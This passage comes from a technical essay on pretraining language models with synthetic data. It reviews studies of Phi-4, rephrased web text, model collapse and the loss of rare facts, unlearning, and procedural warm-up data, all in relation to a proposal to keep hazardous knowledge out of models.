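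The synthetic-only model equalled or beat Phi-3 on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where it did far worse. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more. The gains in maths and code don't prove that leaving out web data helped, because the synthetic data included newer sources that Phi-3 never had. The drop in general knowledge is harder to attribute to that difference, since better synthetic data should have raised the TriviaQA score too.

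The second column suggests that the deficit comes mostly from narrow coverage. Web rewrites, which are also synthetic text, removed about half of it. Unlike the other synthetic data, they draw on a very large and varied set of source pages. A developer might therefore recover a lot of general knowledge without training on any human-written text, but only by drawing on about as much of the web as an ordinary developer would.

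The synthetic-only model still depended heavily on human writing. Its training data was generated from passages of web pages, books and code, and Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in these seed passages could badly degrade the resulting documents. They also found that questions written by people were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones.

To choose the recipe for Phi-4, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and varied where three-quarters of the text came from. Filling that share with synthetic text gave an average score 0.8 points above the recipe they finally chose, but 3 points below it on TriviaQA. They accepted the slightly lower average in order to get the knowledge back. The finished 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

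- 40% synthetic text
- 15% web rewrites
- 15% filtered web text
- 20% code, partly synthetic
- 10% material such as academic papers and books

Phi-4 scores 80.4% on MATH, above the 74.6% of GPT-4o, which generated some of its training data. It also did well on mathematics contests held after Microsoft had finished collecting the data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But on SimpleQA it gets only 3.0% right, while GPT-4o gets 39.4%. Some of that gap may be due to size, since GPT-4o is presumably much larger. Microsoft's later training of Phi-4 also included examples meant to reduce hallucination, which may have made it decline more questions. Still, Phi-4 shows the same strong reasoning and weak recall seen in the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

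The safety proposal needs a model that reasons well but lacks hazardous knowledge. Training on synthetic text alone can produce a model that reasons well and is missing some facts, but those are whichever facts the corpus happened not to cover. Such a model could score poorly on general trivia and still know a lot about virology.

### A thousand models on the same footing

Microsoft's comparisons changed several things at once. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test. They used the same architecture and procedure to train over 1,000 models from random weights, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on up to 200 billion tokens.

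The human-written text came from Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, and was not filtered for quality. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, turned pages from the same scrape into three kinds of synthetic text: Wikipedia-style rephrasings, question-and-answer rephrasings, and textbooks. For the textbooks, it first made an outline from keywords or themes in a page, then generated each chapter from the outline alone. The facts in a chapter therefore came mostly from Mistral's weights.

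Kang and colleagues measured each model's loss on human-written text from 15 sources, including medical abstracts, patents and Wikipedia. Loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixtures did best. At the larger training budgets, a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training as a web-only model to reach the same loss. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind it.

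For models with 1 billion parameters, they summarised the results with a formula:

loss = B/D^β + E

D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text of that kind. B sets how far above E the loss starts, and β sets how quickly it approaches E as D grows. The published coefficients only make sense if D is in billions of tokens.

For web text, B is 1.754, β is 0.556 and the floor, E, is 2.827. At 100 billion tokens, dividing B by 100^0.556 (about 12.9) gives 0.136, and adding E gives a loss of 2.96. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for some of the other corpora.

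| Training text | B | β | E | Loss at 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.754 | 0.556 | 2.827 | 2.96 |
| Rephrased text (Wikipedia style) | 2.088 | 0.489 | 2.749 | 2.97 |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | 1.790 | 0.487 | 2.505 | 2.70 |
| Textbooks | 2.256 | 0.384 | 3.267 | 3.65 |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | 2.066 | 0.447 | 2.612 | 2.88 |

These differences in loss are larger than they look. The textbook model's loss is 0.69 higher than the web model's, so it typically assigns the correct token about half the probability that the web model does. The model trained on one-third rephrased text assigns it about 30% more than the web model does.

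According to the formula, the speed-up from the one-third mixture grows as the target loss falls. The mixture reaches a loss of 2.96 after about 16 billion tokens, a sixth of what the web text needs. It matches 200 billion tokens of web text after about 20 billion, a tenth of the amount. After about 34 billion tokens, its loss drops below 2.827, a level the web text would never reach under the formula. The "5 to 10 times" figure therefore applies to the budgets in the study and is not a fixed property of the mixture.

 

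The floors are uncertain. In a second fit that also varies model size, Kang and colleagues project a lower floor for pure textbooks than for web text, which reverses the order in the table.

Kang and colleagues' results for larger models are less encouraging for fully synthetic training. With 50 billion tokens, their fitted curves put rephrased text alone 0.03 behind web text at 3 billion parameters, and the gap widens to about 0.15 as models grow. This is an extrapolation, and they warn that such trends need checking on models with over 100 billion parameters.

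Measuring loss on human writing also puts synthetic text at a disadvantage. A model trained on tidy English prose is bad at predicting Danish and Turkish words and unusual formatting, which raises its loss without making it worse at most useful work. The comparison included no benchmarks of the kind Microsoft used, so the two sets of results are compatible, because a model can be good at exercises and poor at predicting patents. However, unfiltered web text is a weak baseline, and models trained on a well-filtered web corpus would probably have beaten the synthetic-only models by more.

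The generator was weak by current standards, but a stronger one may not close the gap. Kang and colleagues generated rephrased text with Llama 3 models of three sizes. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model gave better results than text from the 3-billion one, but text from the 70-billion one gave no further improvement. They tested this only in mixtures with up to 20% synthetic text.

### How much synthetic text is too much

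Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best mixture, and settled on roughly 30% for rephrased text. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The 30% figure is approximate because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between. In the main experiments, there was little difference between 33% and 67% rephrased text.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* takes a more favorable view of synthetic data, though the company has a commercial interest because it sells data curation and offers this pipeline as part of its product. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, 7.1 points above a model trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. It matched that model's final score with 7.7 times fewer tokens. But in the comparisons between synthetic datasets, 60% of the training text was ordinary web text from RedPajama. A 3-billion-parameter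 model beat an 8-billion-parameter one in a comparison between two such mixtures, so that result did not test training on synthetic text alone.

The comparison also favours BeyondWeb in other ways. DatologyAI rephrased a high-quality selection from a different web corpus, so its model had better source material as well as better phrasing. Mixtral, an open-weight model, generated Cosmopedia's textbooks, blog posts and stories from web-derived prompts on a set list of topics. The version of Cosmopedia in the test has only 27 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter run needed 72 billion, so DatologyAI repeated it nearly three times. The repetition may not have hurt much, since Abdin and colleagues found that repeating synthetic text 12 times worked better than repeating it 4 times and adding fresh web text.

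A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of rephrasing. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. When the other half was low-quality web text, the model averaged 45.6%. Rephrasing low-quality text raised the average to 48.6%. This is decent evidence that rephrased text is a useful addition to web text, in line with Kang and colleagues' result.

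DatologyAI's claim that synthetic text can make a model more capable than the available human text would allow is weaker. BeyondWeb scored 50.4% in this setting, against 46.2% for 20 billion tokens of original text. But the model that did the rephrasing had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and could add things it knew. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem for a simpler method in the same experiment, and it applies to BeyondWeb too.

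Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They took Pythia models, which had already learned from ordinary text, and fine-tuned them on individual tasks with a mixture of human-written examples and the models' own unfiltered output. They report that models stay stable with up to 20% synthetic data and degrade quickly beyond 30%. Those limits would rule out Phi-4, let alone a fully synthetic model, if they applied to pretraining, but the study did not pretrain any models.

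The main model got only 24.1% of maths problems right before it generated any training examples, so most of the solutions it then learned from were probably wrong. A larger share of synthetic data meant more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The experiment is a reasonable argument against training a weak model on its own unchecked work, but it doesn't establish a limit on what training can achieve with text from a stronger teacher or text grounded in a source.

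The paper's numbers are also unreliable, so the 30% threshold deserves very little weight. The paper gives the maths score with 30% synthetic data as 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another, for the same model and round of training. Its formula for the safe share gives about 16% for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the text puts that model's limit at 27%.

The order of training may matter as much as the ratio of synthetic to real text. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) tests this in very small language models, using synthetic text from a weak teacher. Mixing synthetic and real text throughout left a loss that more training did not remove, while training on synthetic text first and real text afterwards could reduce it. This gives some support to Millidge's idea of a synthetic curriculum with a final round on real data. But the largest model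 in one of the experiments had only 51 million parameters, and Microsoft used the opposite order for Phi-3.

### What the largest models use

There is little public evidence about the largest models. DatologyAI wrote in August 2025 that rephrasing had become the dominant way to make synthetic pretraining data. It listed Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported using rephrasing substantially or gaining from it. DatologyAI gave no proportions, and it has an interest in the method. Kang and colleagues add that Meta described training Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after the initial pretraining.

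Phi-4 is unusual in having a published breakdown of its training data. At least 55% of its training tokens were synthetic, counting rewritten web text, so a 14-billion-parameter model can be trained on mostly synthetic data. One public synthetic dataset from NVIDIA contains 1.5 trillion tokens, so supply is not an obvious obstacle.

No developer appears to have announced a large general-purpose model trained on synthetic text alone. The biggest documented examples are Microsoft's 13-billion-parameter experiment and the PleIAs mixture-of-experts model, with a similar total parameter count. Both are far smaller than the leading models. As Millidge predicted, developers now use a lot of synthetic data because it makes models better, but they have kept using web text for the same reason.

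### Why web text costs a developer control

The natural way to improve the poor general knowledge of a model trained only on synthetic text is to add some web text. This helps because web text covers a huge number of subjects that nobody thought to list, so a developer who adds it can no longer say which subjects the model has seen.

Filtered web text made up only 15% of Phi-4's training tokens, but that came to 1.3 trillion unique tokens. At the reading speed used earlier for SYNTH, one person would need over 30,000 working years to read them, compared with two years for SYNTH's seeds. For an audit, the absolute amount of unread text matters more than its share of the total. Microsoft also added large collections of academic writing, including PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. These collections are excellent for teaching a model science, but they also contain a good deal of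 dual-use virology.

Using the web only as a source of seeds doesn't keep hazardous knowledge out, and may increase the model's exposure to it. Phi-4's training made about 1.2 passes on average over its web text, about 5 over its web rewrites and about 14 over its other synthetic text. A hazardous page would therefore appear roughly once as plain web text, but versions of it would appear repeatedly if it became a seed.

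A developer could filter the web text first, but keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model would then depend on the filter, as it does in ordinary pretraining. The developer could instead add seed topics by hand, as PleIAs did with medicine and law. This keeps the developer in control of what the seeds contain, but it fills only the gaps that somebody notices.

Millidge's short final round on real text is the compromise that takes the least work. One person would need about 25 working years to read a billion tokens, but a large team could do it in a few months. Training on that much text might be enough to teach a model the formats and styles of human writing, which account for some of the loss that Kang and colleagues measured. It is unlikely to restore much general knowledge, because a billion tokens cover relatively few subjects and mention most of their facts only once or twice.

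## Model collapse and the loss of rare knowledge

A developer who keeps web text out of training has to supply all of a model's knowledge through generated text, which tends to leave out rare facts. The loss may be small if one good teacher model generates the corpus once. If each model learns from the previous model's output, the losses add up, which researchers call model collapse. Collapse could help the safety proposal by removing dangerous knowledge, which is rare in ordinary text, but it could also hurt it by removing valuable specialist knowledge, most of which is also rare.

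### How rare facts disappear

Suppose a teacher includes a certain fact in a document with probability p. Each document leaves it out with probability 1 − p, so the chance that a corpus of n independently generated documents never mentions it is:

(1 − p)^n

If each document that a teacher model generates has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular fact, a corpus of a million documents will contain the fact once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. A student model can't learn a missing fact from the corpus unless it can infer it from the other documents. If the student doesn't learn the fact, it can't pass it on if it later becomes a teacher.

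A fact that appears in one synthetic corpus can still disappear in a later round. Its frequency in each corpus depends on its frequency in the previous one, so it drifts up and down by chance, and once it reaches zero it stays there. The table gives the probability that a fact has disappeared, assuming that every corpus is the same size and that each model generates a fact with a probability equal to the fact's frequency in its training data.

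| Expected mentions in the first generated corpus | Missing after 1 generation | Missing after 5 | Missing after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously. Take a Gaussian, or bell curve, and draw n samples from it. Fit a new Gaussian to the samples, draw n more from that, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood fit estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. After k rounds, the expected variance is this fraction of the original:

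(1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 samples per round, 90% of the variance remains after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in nearly all the others. With 100 samples per round, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, or about 13% without the correction.

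Common ways of generating text make the loss worse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, point out that developers often restrict a model to its most probable tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. If the token needed to state a rare fact falls outside that group, p is zero, and the model will never state the fact, however much text it generates.

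### Experiments on models trained on their own output

Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a 64-token continuation of every 64-token block in the articles, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model fine-tuned on real articles had a perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor. The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also contained errors that the first model would never have made. For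 example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

The models in these experiments generated text by beam search, which favours likely continuations and so probably speeds up the loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the test with ordinary random sampling, and performance still declined. After ten generations, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, and the training text contained only 59% of its original rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common). With 30% fresh human text in each generation, perplexity levelled off at 56, and 81% of the rare words remained.

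Le also tested a much simpler model that predicts each word from the two before it. This model lost four in five of its rare words in twelve generations. A calculation based on chance alone, like the one behind the table above, predicted the remaining share to within 3 percentage points throughout. The same calculation predicted that OPT-125m would keep only 33% of its rare words, but it kept 59%. Le attributes this difference to starting every generation again from Meta's pretrained weights, which kept restoring lost words.

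Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people have exaggerated the threat of model collapse. They found eight definitions of the term in the literature, some of which conflict. They also consider it unrealistic to replace all the data in every generation, because existing web data remains available after a model is trained. In the simple setting where a model resamples a list of outcomes, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. For a dataset as large as the public web, this would take trillions of generations.

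Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare data to disappear, though they don't know how much or how quickly. This loss is the kind of collapse that matters most here. A fact with one expected mention in the training data will probably be gone after two generations, long before the model as a whole looks broken. Replacing all the data each generation is an odd assumption about the internet, but it accurately describes a developer who trains each model only on its predecessor's output.

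### Why more text from the same teacher stops helping

Generating a larger corpus reduces the chance of missing a fact, but only if the teacher knows the fact. Dohmatob and colleagues worked out how this changes scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its amount of training data. In their simplest model, facts follow a power law, so the i-th most common fact has a probability proportional to i^−β. A teacher that learned from T₀ examples has probably never seen facts rarer than about rank T₀^(1/β). If a student then trains on T examples from this teacher, its error is roughly

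T^−c + T₀^−c, where c = 1 − 1/β

If β = 1.5, then c is one-third, and a teacher that learned from a million examples knows roughly the 10,000 most common facts. Ignoring constants, a student trained on a million generated examples has an error of 0.02. With a billion generated examples the error is 0.011, and no amount of generated text brings it below 0.01. Training on a billion real examples instead would reduce it to 0.001. Each further generation adds another T₀^−c, or 0.01, to the minimum error, which reaches 0.1 after ten generations.

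In this model, adding even a small share of real data eventually removes the floor. In the example above, with 2% real data, the student's error would stay near the floor until it had seen about 50 million examples, then start falling again. Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The first generation of synthetic text was fairly useful for training and the second was much less useful, but mixing in 2% original text prevented much of the damage.

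In their model, adding real text on very obscure subjects does not help if there is a gap between that text and what the teacher has learned. The added text has to start just beyond the teacher's limit to restore normal scaling. A developer would therefore need a good idea of where the teacher's knowledge ends before choosing what to add.

### Keeping the original text

The simplest remedy is to keep all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with replacing the data each time, using linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The error is then the original multiplied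 by:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates.

They also considered a corpus that grows just as fast but contains only text from the latest model. The terms are then 1/i instead of 1/i², so the error is 2.9 times the original after ten generations and keeps growing slowly. Keeping the original data therefore stops a decline that generating more text only delays.

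Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from random weights on TinyStories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic. This suggests that fully synthetic training can avoid the decline if the original synthetic corpus stays in the training set.

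But rare facts can be lost even when the average error is bounded. When the same researchers trained models to generate pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main kinds of variation but lost details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how accumulation affects the loss of rare data.

Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keep a higher error than models trained on real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

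This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stop growing and still be higher than at the start. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to prevent collapse, but larger amounts are.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Le trained OPT-125m on sentences stating which city each of 2,000 invented people lives in. Some people appeared hundreds of times and others about once. Models that learned only from fresh, accurate text got 55% of the cities right. When 30% of each generation's text was fresh and the previous model generated the rest, accuracy fell to 19%. The same share of fresh text had kept perplexity fairly stable in the Wikipedia experiment, so a mixture that preserves average performance can still lose many individual facts.

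### Checking the generated text

A developer can also discard bad output before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this succeeds for a simple task with two possible answers and unlimited data. Suppose a fraction p of the generated answers are wrong, and a checker keeps a fraction φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. The student learns the right rule if correct answers outnumber wrong ones after the check:

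(1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Without a checker, the student succeeds only if fewer than half the answers are wrong. A checker that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises that limit to 75%, so even a mediocre checker can help a lot.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a model that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it produced 50 answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the model couldn't pick out the accurate one. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while training on answers that passed a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy.

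Choosing a checker is harder for ordinary prose. In a test on news summaries generated by Llama 2, selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting them at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself.

Checking for correctness also can't restore a fact that the teacher never generated, and checking for plausibility can remove the rare facts that remain. Le trained OPT-125m on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, only 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In the simpler word model, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them but also more errors, because errors are improbable too. A developer who wants to keep rare facts therefore needs to check them against a source.

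### One generation or many

A corpus like SYNTH, which PleIAs generated from Wikipedia articles, involves only one round of copying from those seeds. Seeding preserves the facts in the articles because the generator reads each passage and doesn't have to recall it. With about a thousand generated tokens for every seed token, a fact that is rare on the web can become common in training. PleIAs still had to impose random constraints to keep the questions varied. Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence of collapse after one round. Their results are consistent with this benefit of seeding, since textbooks generated largely from a teacher model's memory did worse than rephrased pages.

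Facts from the generator's memory have no such protection, and the formula for missing facts applies to them directly. SYNTH has 78 million rows. If the generators include a fact in one row per billion, there is a 92% chance that the corpus never mentions it. If they include it in one row per 10 million, the chance is 0.04%. The calculation is the same for useful and hazardous facts, so a developer who generates more text to capture the teacher's rare knowledge also captures more of its hazardous knowledge. A student may still not learn a fact that the corpus mentions only a few times.

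Using several teachers should reduce the loss, because one may include what another leaves out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Schaffelder and Gatt showing that models become more fragile when their synthetic data comes from only a few sources. But each additional teacher with web knowledge could also introduce hazardous facts.

A cautious developer might therefore exclude every web-trained teacher. The first teacher would then have to learn from human text that the developer had inspected or filtered. A teacher trained on a corpus small enough to inspect will learn far less than a web-trained one. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model with β = 1.5, a teacher trained on a hundredth as much data learns about a twentieth as many facts. If the developer filters a large web corpus instead, the teacher can learn more, but the safety of the whole chain depends on the filter.

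Such a developer would probably need several generations to reach a capable model, and each could lose more rare knowledge. Reusing the same inspected seeds in each generation would protect the facts in them, and keeping earlier synthetic text would limit the loss of other knowledge. Automatic checks could supply new information in mathematics and code, where a program can test an answer. Most claims about medicine or history cannot be tested as easily, so knowledge of those subjects would depend heavily on the seeds.

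### Whether collapse could remove dangerous knowledge

If rare facts disappear first, a developer might hope that repeated copying would remove dangerous knowledge automatically. The best argument for this is that a dangerous procedure may need several rare facts. In the earlier table, a fact with one expected mention has a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. If a procedure needs five such facts and they survive independently, the chance that all five remain is about one in 10,000.

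However, related facts usually appear in the same documents, so they tend to survive or disappear together. A user could also look up one or two missing steps. Collapse removes rare knowledge whether or not it is dangerous, so the same arithmetic applies to a rare cancer treatment that depends on five obscure facts. Much of the dual-use biology covered by WMDP appears in textbooks and many published papers, so it may be too common to disappear early.

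Chance is also a poor safeguard because some hazardous facts would remain, and the developer wouldn't know which ones. Out of 1,000 hazardous facts with one expected mention each, about 160 would remain after ten generations. Starting each generation from web-trained weights would make this worse, since those weights could restore hazardous facts as they restored rare words in Le's experiment.

Some recent work suggests that models can lose memorised text without losing ability. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, fine-tuned small pretrained models on text the models had generated without a prompt. In Pythia models, this cut word-for-word recall of training passages by over 95%, while benchmark scores held steady or improved. But a model that can no longer reproduce a passage may still retain the facts in it, and the benchmark scores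 suggest that much of the underlying knowledge survived.

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses collapse more deliberately, to remove chosen answers from a trained model. The method needs a list of questions the model should no longer answer, but not the correct answers. For each question, the model generates several responses, and the method tends to pick the ones that share the least wording with the model's original answer. The model then trains on the chosen responses, along with ordinary questions and answers it should remember. Over many rounds, its responses to the listed questions move away from its original answers.

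They tested this on three models with up to 12 billion parameters, after teaching them 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The method removed the chosen answers more thoroughly than six existing methods and preserved more of the models' other abilities. It also remained more effective when the researchers sampled 100 responses per question or forced the model to begin with "The answer is:". After unlearning, the models made up answers, produced gibberish or stated that the information was not available.

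One advantage of the method for hazardous subjects is that a developer wouldn't need to collect dangerous answers to train against. But the developer would still have to think of the right questions, and rewarding different wording could favour a correct answer that the model has only rephrased. This matters much more for a technical explanation than for an invented author's birthplace. Scholten and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the information is gone and leave tests of relearning to future work. Without those tests, a developer can't tell whether someone who downloads the weights could restore the missing answers with a little fine-tuning.

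## Transfer from abstract and simulated data to real tasks

A developer worried about what a teacher model knows could use procedural data instead, since it contains no facts about the world. A model trained only on procedural data would have no hazardous knowledge, but it would have no useful knowledge either and couldn't read English. The data is worth using only if it teaches general skills that carry over to real text. For the safety proposal to work, it would also have to reduce the real text a model needs to an amount people can check.

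### How a rule becomes a training sequence

The simplest cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in one of a few states. A program updates all the cells at once, and each cell's new state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours. In Rule 110, a well-known example, a cell becomes 1 if it or the cell to its right is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Starting from 00010, the program produces:

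00010 → 00110 → 01110 → 11010

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes joining such rows end to end and training a language model on the result. To predict the later rows, the model has to infer how each row follows from the one before.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied version, with a 12-by-12 grid of cells that each have ten possible states. For each sequence, a program fills the grid at random and creates a tiny neural network with random weights. This network computes each cell's next state from the 3-by-3 block around it. The program then divides each grid into 36 patches of four cells and represents each patch as one of 10,000 tokens, one for every possible combination of states. With a marker at each end, a grid takes up 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 54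 successive grids. The program discards sequences that a file-compression tool can shrink to less than half their size, because they are too predictable.

The model has to find regularities in the earlier grids of a sequence and apply them to the next grid. It can't memorise one rule and reuse it, because every sequence has its own rule. It can't tabulate the rule either, because a 3-by-3 block has a billion possible arrangements and a sequence contains fewer than 8,000 cell updates.

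Formal languages give a model practice at using earlier parts of a sequence. In a Dyck language, every sequence consists of correctly nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and the model must track which brackets are still open. A variant, k-Shuffle Dyck, lets brackets of different types cross. In the related "stack" task, the sequence lists items added to the top of a pile or removed from it, and the model must give the pile's final contents.

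Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use attention layers to find earlier tokens. Procedural data seems to train these layers usefully. After training on automata, Lee and colleagues' models had 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues trained a two-layer model to look up one of 30 stored values. It reached 11% accuracy when it started from random weights and 98% when it had first trained on sequences of brackets. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the tokens in the procedural sequences before training, so it came from the structure of the data.

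### Three studies of a procedural warm-up

These skills matter here only if the model retains them after training on real text. Researchers usually test this by training a model briefly on procedural data, resetting the layers that handle its vocabulary, and then training it on ordinary text. They call the first stage procedural pretraining or "pre-pretraining".

Lee and colleagues warmed up models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens, which an ordinary processor can generate within minutes. They then trained the models on 4 to 98 billion tokens of mathematics, code or web text. The warm-up lowered perplexity by about 4 to 9%. For example, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 9 billion tokens of web text reached a perplexity of 13.8 with the warm-up and 14.7 without it. Models with the warm-up also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less training to match the final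 perplexity of those without it. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. On school maths problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. On a set of mixed reasoning tasks, the warm-up helped a lot when the model had four attempts but not when it had one.

Jiang and colleagues used far less procedural data. They first trained models with 124 million parameters on 2.1 million tokens of simple exercises, such as sorting a list, and then on up to 655 million tokens of web text. After this warm-up, a model needed only 55% of the web text to reach the same loss as a baseline trained without it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 82 million procedural tokens and about two-thirds of the baseline's 6.6 billion tokens of web text to match the baseline. However, both baselines trained on only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual compute-efficient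 amount. A warm-up probably helps most in such short runs.

The third study, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* by Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), looked for gains that perplexity doesn't measure. The researchers trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on the stack task, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, and then on 2.69 and 7.20 billion tokens of educational web text. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on questions that require several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born.

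The warm-up raised the smaller model's score on one such benchmark by 3.9 points out of 100, although its perplexity stayed about the same. The gains came from questions where each step depended on the previous answer, with no consistent gain on questions that compared two separate facts. When the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first, the model did worse than one with no warm-up. The stack task helped most at the start of training and did not help after the language training. This supports Millidge's idea of putting synthetic data first, at least for this skill in very small models.

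### Whether the gains hold up

The strongest evidence against these results comes from Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a similar improvement in perplexity (5.4%). They then used smaller random starting values for the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. This change alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9%, and warming up on automata no longer made a difference. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values.

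Stern and colleagues also tested procedural data with its computation counted against a fixed budget. The warm-up never gave a lower loss on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of web text available, repeating them worked better than using part of the budget on brackets or automata. Neither kind of data helped an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

Lee and colleagues reported that 164 million automaton tokens were a better warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. That comparison probably disadvantages natural text, because the researchers restarted the learning schedule between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart harms a model that trains on natural text throughout.

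Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, first on about a billion tokens of brackets and then on up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The bracket training raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 0.6 at 7 billion. In one 3-billion-parameter run, it saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models became better at finding and repeating words from earlier in a passage, but not consistently better at grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and did not vary the starting weights in the way that removed the gain for Stern and colleagues.

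The two studies partly measure different things, since Stern and colleagues rely mainly on loss and Yamaguchi and colleagues on benchmarks. A warm-up could plausibly improve a model's ability to look things up in a long text while barely changing its average loss. But Stern and colleagues found no overall benchmark gain in their longest run either, so the different measures don't explain all of the disagreement.

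Choosing the exercise is also difficult. Removing duplicates from a list was among the most useful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered the scores of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models by 7.2 points on average. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic derivations before about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity fell by only 1%, but the average score on 17 simple language tasks rose from 77.3% to 87.4%. This comparison favours the warm-up because it includes only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up reached 80%.

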